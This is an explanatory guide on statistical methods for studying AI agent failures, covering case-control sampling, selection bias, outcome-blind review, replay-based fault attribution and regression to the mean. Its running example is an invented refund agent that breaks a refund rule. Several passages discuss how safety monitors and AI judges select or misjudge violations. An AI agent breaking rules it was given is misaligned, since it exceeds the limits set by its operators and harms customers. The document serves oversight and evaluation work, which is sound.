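Tool errors and exposed credentials may occur in the same episodes, and a team will want to separate their effects. The usual method is logistic regression, which models the probability *p* of a violation as

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃

Each x is 1 if an episode has that exposure and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficients β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the natural logs of the odds ratios for the three exposures, each with the other two held fixed. The intercept, β₀, is the natural log of the odds of a violation when all three exposures are absent.

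Sampling by outcome multiplies the odds of a violation by f₁/f₀ in every group of episodes, whatever their exposures. This adds log(f₁/f₀) to every episode's log odds, so the intercept shifts by that amount and the other coefficients stay the same.

*Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) showed that researchers can fit a logistic model to case-control data as if they had followed people forward in time. The odds ratios are correct, and so are their margins of error in large samples. Teams can therefore analyze a case-control sample of episodes with standard software, provided they don't treat the intercept or the predicted probabilities as estimates for all episodes.

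The intercept is easy to correct if the team knows the base rate. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend a correction that subtracts

log[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ]

where τ is the true share of events and ȳ is their share of the sample. With all 500 violations and 500 controls, τ is 0.005 and ȳ is 0.5, so the team should subtract log(199), or about 5.29.

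Suppose a model has tool errors as its only exposure. The sample contains 200 violations and 300 controls without a tool error, so the fitted intercept is log(200/300), or −0.41. Subtracting 5.29 gives −5.70, which corresponds to a probability of 0.33%. For an episode with a tool error, adding log(2.25), or 0.81, gives −4.89, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75%. Both probabilities match the rates in the full log.

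Correcting for the sampling requires τ, the base rate, which has to come from a weighted sample like the ones described earlier. If τ is uncertain, the team can repeat the correction for a range of values. Zelig, a statistics package that implements the method, also offers this option. If τ could be anywhere from 0.3% to 0.8%, the risk after a tool error could be from 0.45% to 1.2%, but the odds ratio remains 2.25.

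King and Zeng developed their advice for research on war. Their data covered 303,814 pairs of countries in particular years, of which only 1,042 (0.34%) were at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which can save up to 99% of the variable costs of collecting data. This loses very little precision because each war contributes much more information than each peaceful pair.

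King and Zeng also see this as a way to settle an old quarrel between political scientists who study a few conflicts closely and those who analyze huge datasets of crude measurements. They think both sides are partly right, since most of the information is in the conflicts but researchers still need some peaceful cases. The same compromise suits agent reviews. A team can have people read 1,000 episodes closely instead of running a keyword search on all 100,000, and record things the search would miss.

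King and Zeng also warn that standard logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, even in samples of several thousand, and they provide a separate correction for this. A team with only 20 or 30 confirmed violations shouldn't put much trust in the probabilities its model predicts.

Rare exposures cause difficulties too. The standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio is approximately

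√( 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d )

where the letters now stand for the counts in the sample. The smallest count matters most. For tool errors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 1.7 to 2.9. For exposed credentials, it is about 4 to 28, because only five of the 500 controls had any. Had the random draw produced two such controls instead of five, the estimated odds ratio would have been 28 instead of 11.

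Reading more controls would help, but searching the transcripts automatically may take less work. Cain and Breslow (1988) point out that randomly sampling sick and healthy people gives unbiased results but can be very inefficient if researchers already know everyone's exposure and ignore it. Here, a program can search all 100,000 transcripts for text that looks like an access key. If the search is accurate, it will find 995 exposed episodes among the 99,500 without a violation, and the interval will narrow to about 8 to 15. People then need to read transcripts only to identify exposures that require judgment, such as whether an instruction was really urgent.

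### Strength and share

Exposed credentials have by far the highest odds ratio, but they were present in only 50 of the 500 violations, so even a perfect fix could not prevent the other 450. To decide what to fix first, a team also needs to know how many violations each exposure accounts for.

Suppose that tool errors really do cause the higher violation rate that follows them. In the full log, 40,100 episodes had a tool error, and 300 of these were violations. At the 0.33% rate of the other episodes, there would have been about 134. The remaining 166 violations, a third of the total, are the share attributable to tool errors. When the outcome is rare, the team can calculate this share from the case-control sample alone:

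share of violations with the exposure × (1 − 1 / odds ratio)

For tool errors, this is 0.6 × (1 − 1/2.25), or 33%. For exposed credentials, it is 0.1 × (1 − 1/11), or 9%. For urgent instructions, it is zero.

The share of violations that a cause accounts for can be much more certain than its odds ratio. Exposed credentials would account for 7.5% of violations if their true odds ratio were 4 instead of 11, and 9.6% if it were 28. Uncertainty about how dangerous exposed credentials are therefore makes little difference to the estimate of how many violations the team could prevent by hiding them.

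Which exposure to address first depends on what the team can do about it. Making the tools more reliable would prevent the most violations, but exposed credentials are a much better trigger for pausing episodes until a person has checked them. About one in 21 episodes with exposed credentials is a violation, compared with one in 134 after a tool error. Violations that involve credentials may also do more harm, but these calculations don't measure harm.

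The shares for different causes can overlap and don't have to add up to 100%. If some violations happen only when a tool fails and the agent can also see a password, fixing either problem would prevent them, so they count toward both shares. Adding 33% and 9% could therefore overstate the share of violations the team would prevent by fixing both.

All of these shares are valid only if the links are causal, which a case-control comparison can't establish by itself. For example, tool errors may be more common on complicated orders, which may also lead to violations for other reasons. Comparing violations with ordinary episodes of the same task partly solves this problem. A more direct test is to restart the agent many times from the same point, with and without the tool error, and count the violations.

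### The temperatures of the undamaged flights

The best-known example of a missing comparison is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers and managers held a three-hour teleconference about whether to launch the next morning, when the temperature was forecast to be 31°F. Some engineers thought the cold would make the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, too stiff to seal in time, which would let hot gas escape.

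On seven earlier flights, gas had damaged or leaked past the O-rings in these joints. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reanalyzed the records in 1989. Their introduction, reprinted in Cherry's University of Waterloo teaching note *Challenger*, describes a plot of the number of affected O-rings on each of the seven flights against joint temperature. The flight at 53°F had three affected O-rings, the flight at 75°F had two, and the other five, at 57°F, 58°F, 63°F, 70°F and 70°F, had one each. The points formed a rough U, and the participants concluded that past flights provided no evidence of a temperature effect.

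The plot left out every flight without damage, because people felt that those flights held no information about temperature. Montana State University's *Challenger Shuttle O-Ring Data* reproduces the statisticians' table of all 23 flights, which gives a very different picture:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53°F to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

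Among the damaged flights alone, problems were about as common in warm weather as in cold. But all four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 0.4% chance that the seven damaged flights included all four of the coldest.

Challenger launched on the morning of January 28. A joint in one of its boosters leaked, the shuttle broke up, and all seven people on board died. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident made the same comparison. It counted 24 flights, including one whose boosters had sunk before anyone could inspect them, and found damage on three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. It concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link between damage and cold, and that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had done one.

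The 23 flights were enough to show that temperature mattered. That was a strong reason not to launch at 31°F, which was 22 degrees colder than any of them, even though no one could tell from those flights exactly how dangerous a launch that cold would be.

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) dispute the popular version of this story, which blames the engineers for failing to draw the right graph. They write that the engineers knew the O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had argued against the launch, had requested launch temperatures and other data the previous September and received none of it.

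This is hard to reconcile with the statisticians' statement that a plot of seven flights played an important role in the discussion. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, told the Presidential Commission that much of the data was inconclusive, because the second-worst leak in this kind of joint had happened at about the highest launch temperature. His testimony suggests that the two flights strongly influenced the discussion. On either account, the discussion left out the undamaged flights.

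The engineers nevertheless correctly recommended against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers accepted the recommendation at first, then reversed it after NASA asked them to reconsider. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers had relied partly on examining failures closely. The leak at 53°F had left black soot along a long stretch of the joint, while the one at 75°F had left a shorter, light gray trace.

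They also had an experiment in which an engineer squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart, as happens in the joint at ignition. At 100°F, the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

A team can learn something about causes by looking closely at failures, especially if it can measure their severity and test the suspected mechanism directly. But the evidence from two flights and a bench test did not persuade the people who made the decision. Nobody can know whether data from the other flights would have persuaded them, but it would at least have answered the objection that damage also happened in warm weather. Teams that run agents seldom have Boisjoly's difficulty getting the missing data, because their logs already contain the ordinary episodes.

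### Agents that learn from their own failures

Some agent systems automatically search their past episodes for lessons, so the choice of episodes affects what the agent does next as well as what people believe about it. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a library of written advice without changing the agent's model. After each round of tasks, a second language model reads the transcripts and writes new entries. The agent receives the most relevant entries when it starts a similar task.

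One type of entry is a decision rule, such as what to do when a certain action fails. The instructions for writing these rules depend on which transcripts are available for that type of task. If all of them are failures, the system prompts the model to identify repeated mistakes, guess the correct approach from the error messages, and write rules that would prevent the failures. If there are both successes and failures, a mixture the prompt describes as "ideal for contrastive analysis", the model looks for the earliest point where a successful agent and a failed one acted differently, and derives a rule from the difference.

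In the failure-only mode, the model has the same problem as the team that noticed urgent instructions in 80% of its violations. It can count how often something occurs in failures, but it can't check whether successful agents did the same thing.

An example from the study shows how reading only failures could mislead a reviewer. An agent had to buy yellow, machine-washable pillow covers in an online shop within 15 steps. Four versions of the agent, each given only one type of advice, failed in the same way. They opened the product's "Features" tab, tried to buy from there, got an error and kept trying until they ran out of steps. Someone who read only these four transcripts might reasonably conclude that agents should avoid the tab.

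But the version with the full library also opened the tab, tried to buy from there and got the same error. It then went back to the main product page and completed the purchase on the ninth step. The runs differed in how the agent responded to the error. A rule against opening the tab might also have prevented the failures, but it would have stopped the agent from checking there whether the covers were machine-washable.

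Comparing a failed run with an ordinary one gives weak evidence of what caused the failure, since the two usually differ in several ways and the earliest difference may be harmless. But the comparison is a good source of hypotheses, which a team can check by counting how often the suspected mistake occurs across a larger set of failures and successes.

The full system raised the agent's success rate from 75.4% to 96.3% on 134 simulated household tasks, and from 30% to 42% on 100 shopping tasks. Zhu and colleagues did not test the failure-only rules separately, so their results don't show how good those rules are. Rules drawn from failures evidently weren't essential for the household tasks, because the agent reached 97.0% when the library held only step-by-step procedures, which the system writes from successful episodes alone.

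Zhao and colleagues also chose which runs to examine based on the question. To study root causes, they identified what triggered the decisive error in each failed run, and concluded that most failures came from epistemic errors (roughly, mistakes in how the agent used information). This is more informative than a list of common features, because two people judged each failed run separately and mostly agreed. But both judges knew that the run had failed, and the result only describes what share of failures came from these errors. Successful agents may make the same mistakes almost as often and correct them in time. To study recovery, Zhao and colleagues therefore examined successful runs as well, looking for decisive errors that the agent had overcome.

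Zhu and colleagues have a partial safeguard against bad advice, which is to score each entry in the library by what happens when the agent uses it:

(successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

A new entry starts with a score of 0.5, and the system deletes entries that still score very low after at least five uses. This should eventually remove advice that does serious harm. It is much less effective against advice that does nothing, because the score has no comparison group. The agent already succeeded at 96.8% of the cleaning tasks before it had a library, so a useless rule about cleaning would score about 0.97 after enough uses and look like one of the best entries. To find out whether a rule helps, the system would have to compare episodes that used it with similar episodes that didn't.

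## Choosing which ordinary episodes to compare

The team in the invented example drew its 500 controls at random from all the episodes without a violation. In some of those episodes, the agent may never have had a chance to break the refund rule. For example, a customer may only have asked when a restaurant opens, which the agent may be able to answer without a tool. Suppose that 30% of the ordinary episodes were like this and had no tool errors. Since 40% of all ordinary episodes had a tool error, 57% of the rest must have had one. If the team drew its controls only from the rest, the odds ratio for tool errors would drop from 2.25 to about 1.1. Nearly all of the apparent effect would therefore have come from including controls in which the agent had no refund decision to make.

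### Episodes that could have been cases

To avoid this, epidemiologists use the principle that controls should be people who "would have become study cases" if they had developed the disease during the study (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992, *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies*). The people who meet this condition make up the *study base*. For an agent, the study base consists of the episodes that would be among the team's cases if the agent had broken the rule in them.

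The base depends on how the team found its cases. If it checked every refund request in March, the base is those requests. If its cases came from complaints, the base is the episodes in which the customer would have complained about a violation, but logs don't record who would have complained.

Wacholder and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in studies of male infertility. A man becomes a case only if he is trying to have children and seeks medical help. If the controls include men who would never see a doctor about infertility, anything associated with seeing doctors may seem to be linked to infertility. Similarly, if business customers complain more readily than others, a team that compares episodes that drew complaints with random ones may conclude that business accounts lead to violations.

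A team can narrow the base as long as it applies the same exclusions to cases and controls. Leaving out all refunds under $20 only changes which refunds the study is about. But if the team leaves out long episodes only from the controls, because they are tedious to read, long episodes will look dangerous. Wacholder and colleagues criticize a design that dropped potential controls who had moved house but kept cases who had. The controls need to resemble the agent's traffic as a whole if the team is estimating a base rate, but not if it is studying the effect of an exposure.

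### Why failures look longer than successes

Even when every episode could have been a case, some tasks are much harder than others, which can make failures differ from successes in ways unrelated to why the agent failed. Run length is a good example. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed attempts by three coding agents to fix real software bugs. Failed attempts were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average, depending on the agent and the set of bugs. The researchers suggested that stopping runs early could save computing power on "doomed attempts".

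Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested this finding on 9,374 runs by 19 agents. All the agents attempted the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of bugs in open-source Python projects. The finding held when they compared each agent's failures with its own successes. Every agent's failures were longer, by between 14% and 112%.

They then compared runs on the same task. On the 416 tasks where some agents succeeded and others failed, successful runs took 44.0 steps on average and failed runs took 39.6, or 10% fewer. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks (63%).

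Both results can be true because every agent took more steps on harder tasks. An agent's failures are mostly on hard tasks, so they are long, but its successes on hard tasks are long too. An invented example shows how this can reverse the comparison. A careful agent takes 40 steps on every easy task and 60 on every hard one, and succeeds at 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones. A hasty agent takes 30 and 50 steps, and succeeds at 60% and 10%. Each attempts 100 tasks of each kind:

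| Runs compared | Average steps in successes | Average steps in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, all tasks | 47 | 57 |
| Hasty agent, all tasks | 33 | 44 |
| Easy tasks, both agents | 36 | 32 |
| Hard tasks, both agents | 58 | 54 |

In this example, an agent takes the same number of steps on a given kind of task whether it succeeds or fails. The first two rows differ only because failures are more often on hard tasks, and the last two differ only because successes more often come from the careful agent.

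The within-task result doesn't show that an agent would do better if it took more steps. Each agent attempted each task only once, so Mehtiyev and Assunção had to compare different agents on the same task. They acknowledge that this controls for task difficulty but not for agent ability.

The same caution applies to the habits recommended instead of length as signs of success. Agents that read more of the code before their first edit tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents. But each agent kept to its habits regardless of the task's complexity, and agents built on the same recent language model succeeded and failed on mostly the same tasks. Reading first may simply be something better models do. Agents' checking of their own work was also associated with success, yet one agent solved 78% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on checking.

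For a given agent, long runs are still more likely to fail than short ones, so it is reasonable to review them first. But length is a poor reason to stop a run, because a step limit would also cut off successful runs on hard tasks. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a link between length and failure does not establish that changing the limit would improve success.

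### Repeated runs and matched pairs

If the same model attempts the same task several times, neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain why one attempt succeeded and another failed. In Lee's *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), 22 models attempted 108 office and software tasks three times each. In 515 combinations of model and task, or 22.5%, the model both succeeded and failed at least once. Mixed results like these seem to be common. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a set of scientific programming tasks, 28.0% of combinations had both outcomes within three attempts.

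Lee examined whether successful runs used more conventional tools. Lee compared each run with the usual set of tools for its task, meaning the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. A run's score is the number of tools in both the run and the usual set, divided by the number in either. If the usual set has four tools and a run uses three of them plus one other, its score is 3/5, or 0.6.

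Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task, and 0.053 higher after adjusting for length. Lee estimates that a difference of 0.060 corresponds to a success rate about five percentage points higher, and concludes that drifting away from the usual tools causes failures.

This comparison is much fairer than one between different agents, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. An agent may try unusual tools because it has already misunderstood the task. The timing fits this explanation at least as well, since the two groups of runs were indistinguishable in the first half and clearly different only near the end. Lee acknowledges that something unobserved could cause both the drift and the failure, and proposes an experiment that would steer some runs back to the usual tools partway through. The results also don't apply to the 65%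 of combinations in which the model failed all three times.

Teams seldom have repeated runs of a real customer's request, but they can pair each violation with a harmless episode that involves a similar order. This is called *matching*. Wacholder and colleagues give the example of using siblings as controls to reduce genetic differences between the groups. Suppose the team makes 500 such pairs. In 80 of them only the violation had a tool error, in 60 only the harmless episode did, and in the other 360 both or neither did. Those 360 pairs provide no evidence about whether tool errors matter, so the odds ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3. In that case, much of the original 2.25 came from complicated orders, which have more tool errors and more violations.

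If the team matches episodes on a characteristic, such as the type of order, it can no longer estimate the effect of that characteristic. It should also avoid matching on the results of a tool error, such as the number of retries, because that could hide part of the effect it is trying to measure.

### When the monitor reacts to the exposure

A team that reads only flagged violations may have no comparable controls. Suppose the monitor in the invented example treats exposed credentials as a warning sign. It flags all 50 violations with exposed credentials but only 250 of the other 450. The odds of exposed credentials are then 50/250 among flagged violations, almost twice the 50/450 among all violations, and the odds ratio rises from 11 to about 20.

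It may seem fairer to take the controls from the flagged episodes too, so that both groups went through the same monitor. This can be far worse. If the monitor reacts to passwords, many of its 700 false alarms will contain one. Suppose half of them do:

| Violations | Controls | Odds ratio for exposed credentials |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | Random harmless episodes | 11 |
| The 300 flagged | Random harmless episodes | 20 |
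| The 300 flagged | Flagged harmless episodes | 0.2 |

In the last row, exposed credentials appear to protect against violations. Something must have triggered the monitor in each flagged episode, and when there was no violation, the trigger was often a password. The study base also requires episodes that the monitor *would have* flagged if the agent had broken the rule, which are not the same as harmless episodes that it did flag.

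This is an example of *Berkson's bias*. In 1946, Joseph Berkson showed that two unrelated diseases can seem linked among hospital patients, because either one makes admission more likely. The problem affects any case-control study that uses hospital patients as controls. Wacholder, Chatterjee and Hartge (2002), in *Joint Effect of Genes and Environment Distorted by Selection Biases*, warn against choosing controls who are in the hospital for a disease that the exposure causes or prevents. If Doll and Hill had taken all their controls from patients with smoking-related heart disease, smoking would have looked less dangerous than it is.

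If the team knew that the monitor catches 250 of the 450 violations without exposed credentials, it could count each of the 250 as 1.8 violations and recover the odds ratio of 11. It would need a random sample of unflagged episodes to find that out. The team could also hide passwords from the monitor and rescore the episodes, so that passwords no longer affect which violations the monitor finds.

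Selection bias may be easier to correct for other exposures. Wacholder and colleagues explain that if researchers know what influenced the selection, they can adjust for it as they would for any other confounder. The team could study tool errors separately in episodes with and without exposed credentials. This works only if tool errors don't also trigger the monitor.

Researchers sometimes use two control groups when they are unsure which to trust. *Selection bias*, a report on a study of repeat vaccination against tuberculosis, recommends this and advises against recruiting controls where people get the vaccine. A team studying tool errors would make the equivalent mistake if it took its controls from an automatic log of tool problems.

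### Comparing the worst episodes with the best

The best episodes are also a poor comparison group for the worst ones, because they are not ordinary. An episode may need to go smoothly from start to finish to get a top score, so perhaps only 5% of the 500 best episodes had a tool error. Using these as controls would give an odds ratio of 28.5 instead of 2.25.

Psychologists often do something similar when they study only people with very high or very low scores on a test. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) traces the method to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent. The method makes a relationship easier to detect but also makes it look stronger than it is.

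The size of this effect is easy to work out if both quantities follow a normal distribution. Suppose a team gives every episode a quality score and finds the correlation *r* between the score and some feature, such as the length of the customer's first message. If the team keeps only a share *p* of episodes at each end of the score, the correlation becomes

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²), where k² = 1 + xh/p

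Here *x* is the cutoff in standard deviations from the mean, and *h* is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For the top and bottom 1%, *x* is 2.33 and *h* is 0.0267, so k² is about 7.2. The variance of the scores the team keeps is therefore about 7.2 times that of the full set. The relationship between the score and the feature hasn't changed, but the scores now vary far more relative to everything else that affects the feature.

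| Episodes kept | Correlation | Share of variation it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 9% |
| Top and bottom 25% | 0.39 | 16% |
| Top and bottom 10% | 0.49 | 24% |
| Top and bottom 1% | 0.64 | 42% |

So a weak link that a team would probably ignore in the full log can look like a major finding. Preacher and colleagues quote the statistician Leonard Feldt, who warned in 1961 that the method can lead a researcher "to exaggerate the importance of trivial results".

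They recommend using the full range of data or reporting the raw regression slope. Selection doesn't distort that slope when researchers select on one variable and use it to predict the other. But teams that select episodes by score usually want to find out how the score depends on something else. In the last row of the table, the slope for predicting the score from message length would be 4.6 times too steep. A team that knows how much scores vary in the full log can instead correct the correlation by using the formula in reverse.

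Leaving out the middle can also hide a relationship completely. If the agent does badly with both very short and very long messages, a comparison of the shortest 1% with the longest 1% may find no difference. Comparing extremes is most defensible when measuring each case takes a lot of time or money, a straight-line relationship is plausible, and the only question is whether that relationship exists. Even then, the best groups to compare are roughly the top and bottom 27%, rather than the most extreme cases, according to the work that Preacher and colleagues review.

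### Reviewers who know how the episode ended

Choosing the right controls is not enough if reviewers read them differently from the violations. Wacholder and colleagues also require comparable accuracy, meaning that researchers should measure the exposure equally well in both groups. This is difficult when the exposure is a judgment, such as whether the agent was careless, because a bad ending can make the agent's earlier actions look worse.

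Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, measured this bias in medicine. They took 21 real cases in which patients had been harmed under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care in one version of each case.

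The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. The raters were experienced doctors judging care in their own field, so expertise evidently doesn't prevent the bias.

An effect of this size could easily make an unrelated fault look like a cause. Suppose the agent overlooks a warning in 30% of violations and 30% of harmless episodes. If knowing about the violation leads reviewers to report this fault in 60% of violations, the odds ratio will be 3.5 instead of 1. Reviewers are less likely to disagree about whether a tool returned an error, so the bias should matter less for exposures that a program can detect.

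The obvious remedy is to hide the outcome from reviewers. PSNet, the patient-safety website of a US health agency, advises reviewers of diagnostic errors to judge the process without learning what happened to the patient. For the refund agent, the team could end each transcript just before the agent decides on the refund, and mix violations with controls so reviewers can't tell which is which.

AI judges need similar protection. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent correctly moved 200 rows of data to a new database. Two AI judges inspected the database and confirmed that all 200 rows were there. But one of them had also received a false note from an earlier screening, and it failed the run with a score of 0.70. The judge without the note gave the run 0.99. If a team tells an AI judge why the monitor flagged an episode, the judge may just repeat the monitor's opinion.

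### Re-running from the blamed step

Reviewers who read a failed episode often name the step where it went wrong. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one where the agent decided on it. The only direct way to check is to put the agent back at an earlier point and let it continue. Few researchers do this. For *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), two AI coders classified 41 papers on agent failures. One found a single paper that restored a working state mid-run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

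One version of the test is to correct the suspected step. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several replacements for a step, and the system reruns everything after it. The step counts as a cause if at least one replacement turns the failure into a success. But a rerun may also succeed by luck. If the agent has a 40% chance of success from that point whichever replacement is used, at least one of five reruns will succeed 92% of the time, and almost any step will look like a cause.

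*ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore pairs each corrected run with a placebo, a run that restarts from the same point without the correction. It also gives a reason to doubt that agreement with human labels is a good test of AI judges. In earlier research it cites, always blaming the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time on existing sets of failures. On failures whose decisive step a re-run could confirm, that strategy did little better than chance.

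Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested labels on a larger scale. They ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and selected failed runs from tasks that it had solved between two and six times. They then restarted the agent from many points in each failed run to estimate V(hₜ), its probability of success when it continues from the first *t* steps. The drop at a step is

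Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

If the agent has a 50% chance of success before a step and a 20% chance after it, that step lowered its chance of success by 30 percentage points. The researchers restarted the agent 15,576 times to analyze 47 failed runs.

The researchers asked four AI judges to name the first mistake in each run, which produced 162 labels and 26 answers of "no mistake". The agent's chance of success did not drop at 66% of the labeled steps. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The two newest judges also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs that the researchers had mixed in. A human annotator who didn't know the outcomes found a mistake in only 1 of those 10 runs. But of the 10 steps tested from that annotator's labels, 5 also showed no drop in the chance of success. A second, weaker agent gave similar results.

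The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through a run, often when the agent was reading code and settled on a wrong explanation of the bug. The judges more often blamed a later edit based on that explanation. Such early misreadings may also explain why Lee found no difference between the first halves of successful and failed runs, since an agent that misunderstands a file uses the same tool as one that reads it correctly. The two studies used different tasks, though, so this is only a possibility.

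In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, and no one step caused most of the drop. Reviewers who are asked to identify a single mistake in such a run have to pick one more or less arbitrarily.

Shen and colleagues' results are strong evidence against treating these labels as known causes, but they don't show that two thirds of the labels were wrong. Most estimates at the labeled steps used about 16 restarts before the step and 16 after, so they could easily miss a real drop of 10 percentage points. More importantly, the method compares a step with what the agent usually does at that point, so a habitual mistake can barely appear in the measurements even when it is the most important one to fix. Suppose the refund agent misreads a time-out 95% of the time, and has a 10% chance of handling the order correctly if it does and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Before the misreading,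 its overall chance is 14%, so the misreading lowers it by only 4 points, but correcting that step would raise it to 90%.

Restarting from before a step helps show where a run departed from the agent's normal behavior, and correcting the step helps show what to fix. Shen and colleagues also compared places to restart a failing run. In calculations from their measurements, restarting at the best point raised the average success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting where a judge had placed the mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. The judges' labels were therefore a poor guide to where to restart, even if some of them correctly identified mistakes.

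Re-running requires an accurate copy of the situation at the chosen step. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 74% of the runs they tried, because the others printed values that changed each time. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses the separate problem of deciding which reconstructed states are sound enough to use. Re-running a customer-service agent would be even harder, because the team would need a copy of the order database and a simulated customer to answer the agent's questions.

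To test time-outs this way, the team in the invented example could restart 20 violations from just before the time-out, with and without a working tool. They should be a random sample of violations, because those the monitor flagged may be unusually sensitive to time-outs. Shen and colleagues needed about 331 restarts per failed run to search for the cause step by step, so it makes sense to first compare violations with well-chosen controls, then use restarts only for the few exposures that still look suspicious.

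## Judging whether a fix worked or one agent is worse than another

Suppose the team in the invented example blames time-outs and adds an instruction on how to handle them. It tests the changed agent on the 300 orders behind the flagged violations, and only 90 end in a violation. This 70% drop could have happened without the fix, because the team chose only orders on which the agent had broken the rule, which made the earlier rate 100%. If the agent has a 30% chance of breaking the rule on each of about 1,670 orders and no chance on the rest, it will produce about 500 violations in all. Rerunning any 300 of those 1,670 orders would then produce about 90 violations with no fix.

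This is *regression to the mean*, where items picked for extreme values on a noisy measure tend to be less extreme when measured again. Morton and Torgerson (2005) warn in *Regression to the mean* that people can mistake this change for the effect of a treatment.

### Galton's tall parents

The scientist Francis Galton described the effect in his 1886 paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*. He compared the heights of 930 adult children with the average height of their two parents, after multiplying every woman's height by 1.08 to put it on the same scale as the men's. The children's distance from the population average of 68¼ inches was typically two thirds of their parents' distance, so parents three inches above average typically had children about two inches above it.

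When two measurements are related but not perfectly, cases that are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other, whichever measurement comes first. This doesn't require a process that pulls them toward the average. Galton thought that unusually tall or short parents had children closer to average height because remote ancestors, who were average as a group, diluted what the children inherited. But his table showed the same pattern in the other direction. A man's parents were typically only a third as far from the average as he was, so a man three inches above average had parents about one inch above, and children can't have diluted their parents' height. Likewise, if the agent had handled the same 300 orders a month *before* the violations, those episodes would also have looked better.

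### How far an extreme group falls back

The size of the effect depends on how noisy the scores are. Let an episode's observed score be

X = T + e

where T is the stable part and e is noise that averages zero. T is the average score the agent would get if it handled the same order many times. The noise covers whatever varies, including what the agent happened to do and how the monitor happened to score it. If the noise is unrelated to T, the *reliability* of the score is the share of its variation that is stable:

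ρ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

Episodes with a very high X tend to have both a high T and a large positive e. If T and e follow normal distributions and μ is the average score, then the average T among episodes with a given X is

μ + ρ(X − μ)

A new run of the same order has the same T but fresh noise that averages zero, so this is also the expected second score. If the selected group's average is a distance d above μ, its second average will be ρd above μ. The expected fall is therefore

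(1 − ρ) × d

Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in a paper also called *Regression to the mean*, give an equivalent formula for people whose first measurement is above a cutoff. The top 1% of normally distributed scores average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If the reliability is 0.6, the same orders will average 1.60 the second time, even though the agent hasn't changed. For the top 10%, the fall is smaller, from 1.75 to 1.05.

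Part of the noise comes from the scoring. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.81 for scores that language models gave to the same turns of conversation, so about 19% of the variation was noise. With that reliability, the top 1% would fall from 2.67 to 2.16 if a monitor scored the same transcripts again. The fall will be larger if the agent also handles the orders again, because its behavior varies too.

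Teams can also create the effect by acting after an unusually bad week. Suppose the 100,000 episodes cover 50 weeks, with an average of ten violations a week. Even if the agent never changes, there is about an even chance that at least one week will have 18 or more. If a team responds to such a week with a new instruction, the count will probably drop back to around ten even if the instruction has no effect.

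### The support assistant at Argonne

Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, measured this kind of change directly. They work with an assistant that answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Its logs suggested that it often asked a clarifying question when it already had enough information to answer. The researchers changed its standing instructions and tested the old and new versions on 288 questions derived from real traffic, using two language models. They also ran the old version a second time, without reusing stored answers:

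| Answers with a clarifying question, out of 288 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions, first run | 145 | 69 |
| Old instructions, run again | 128 | 68 |
| New instructions | 101 | 37 |

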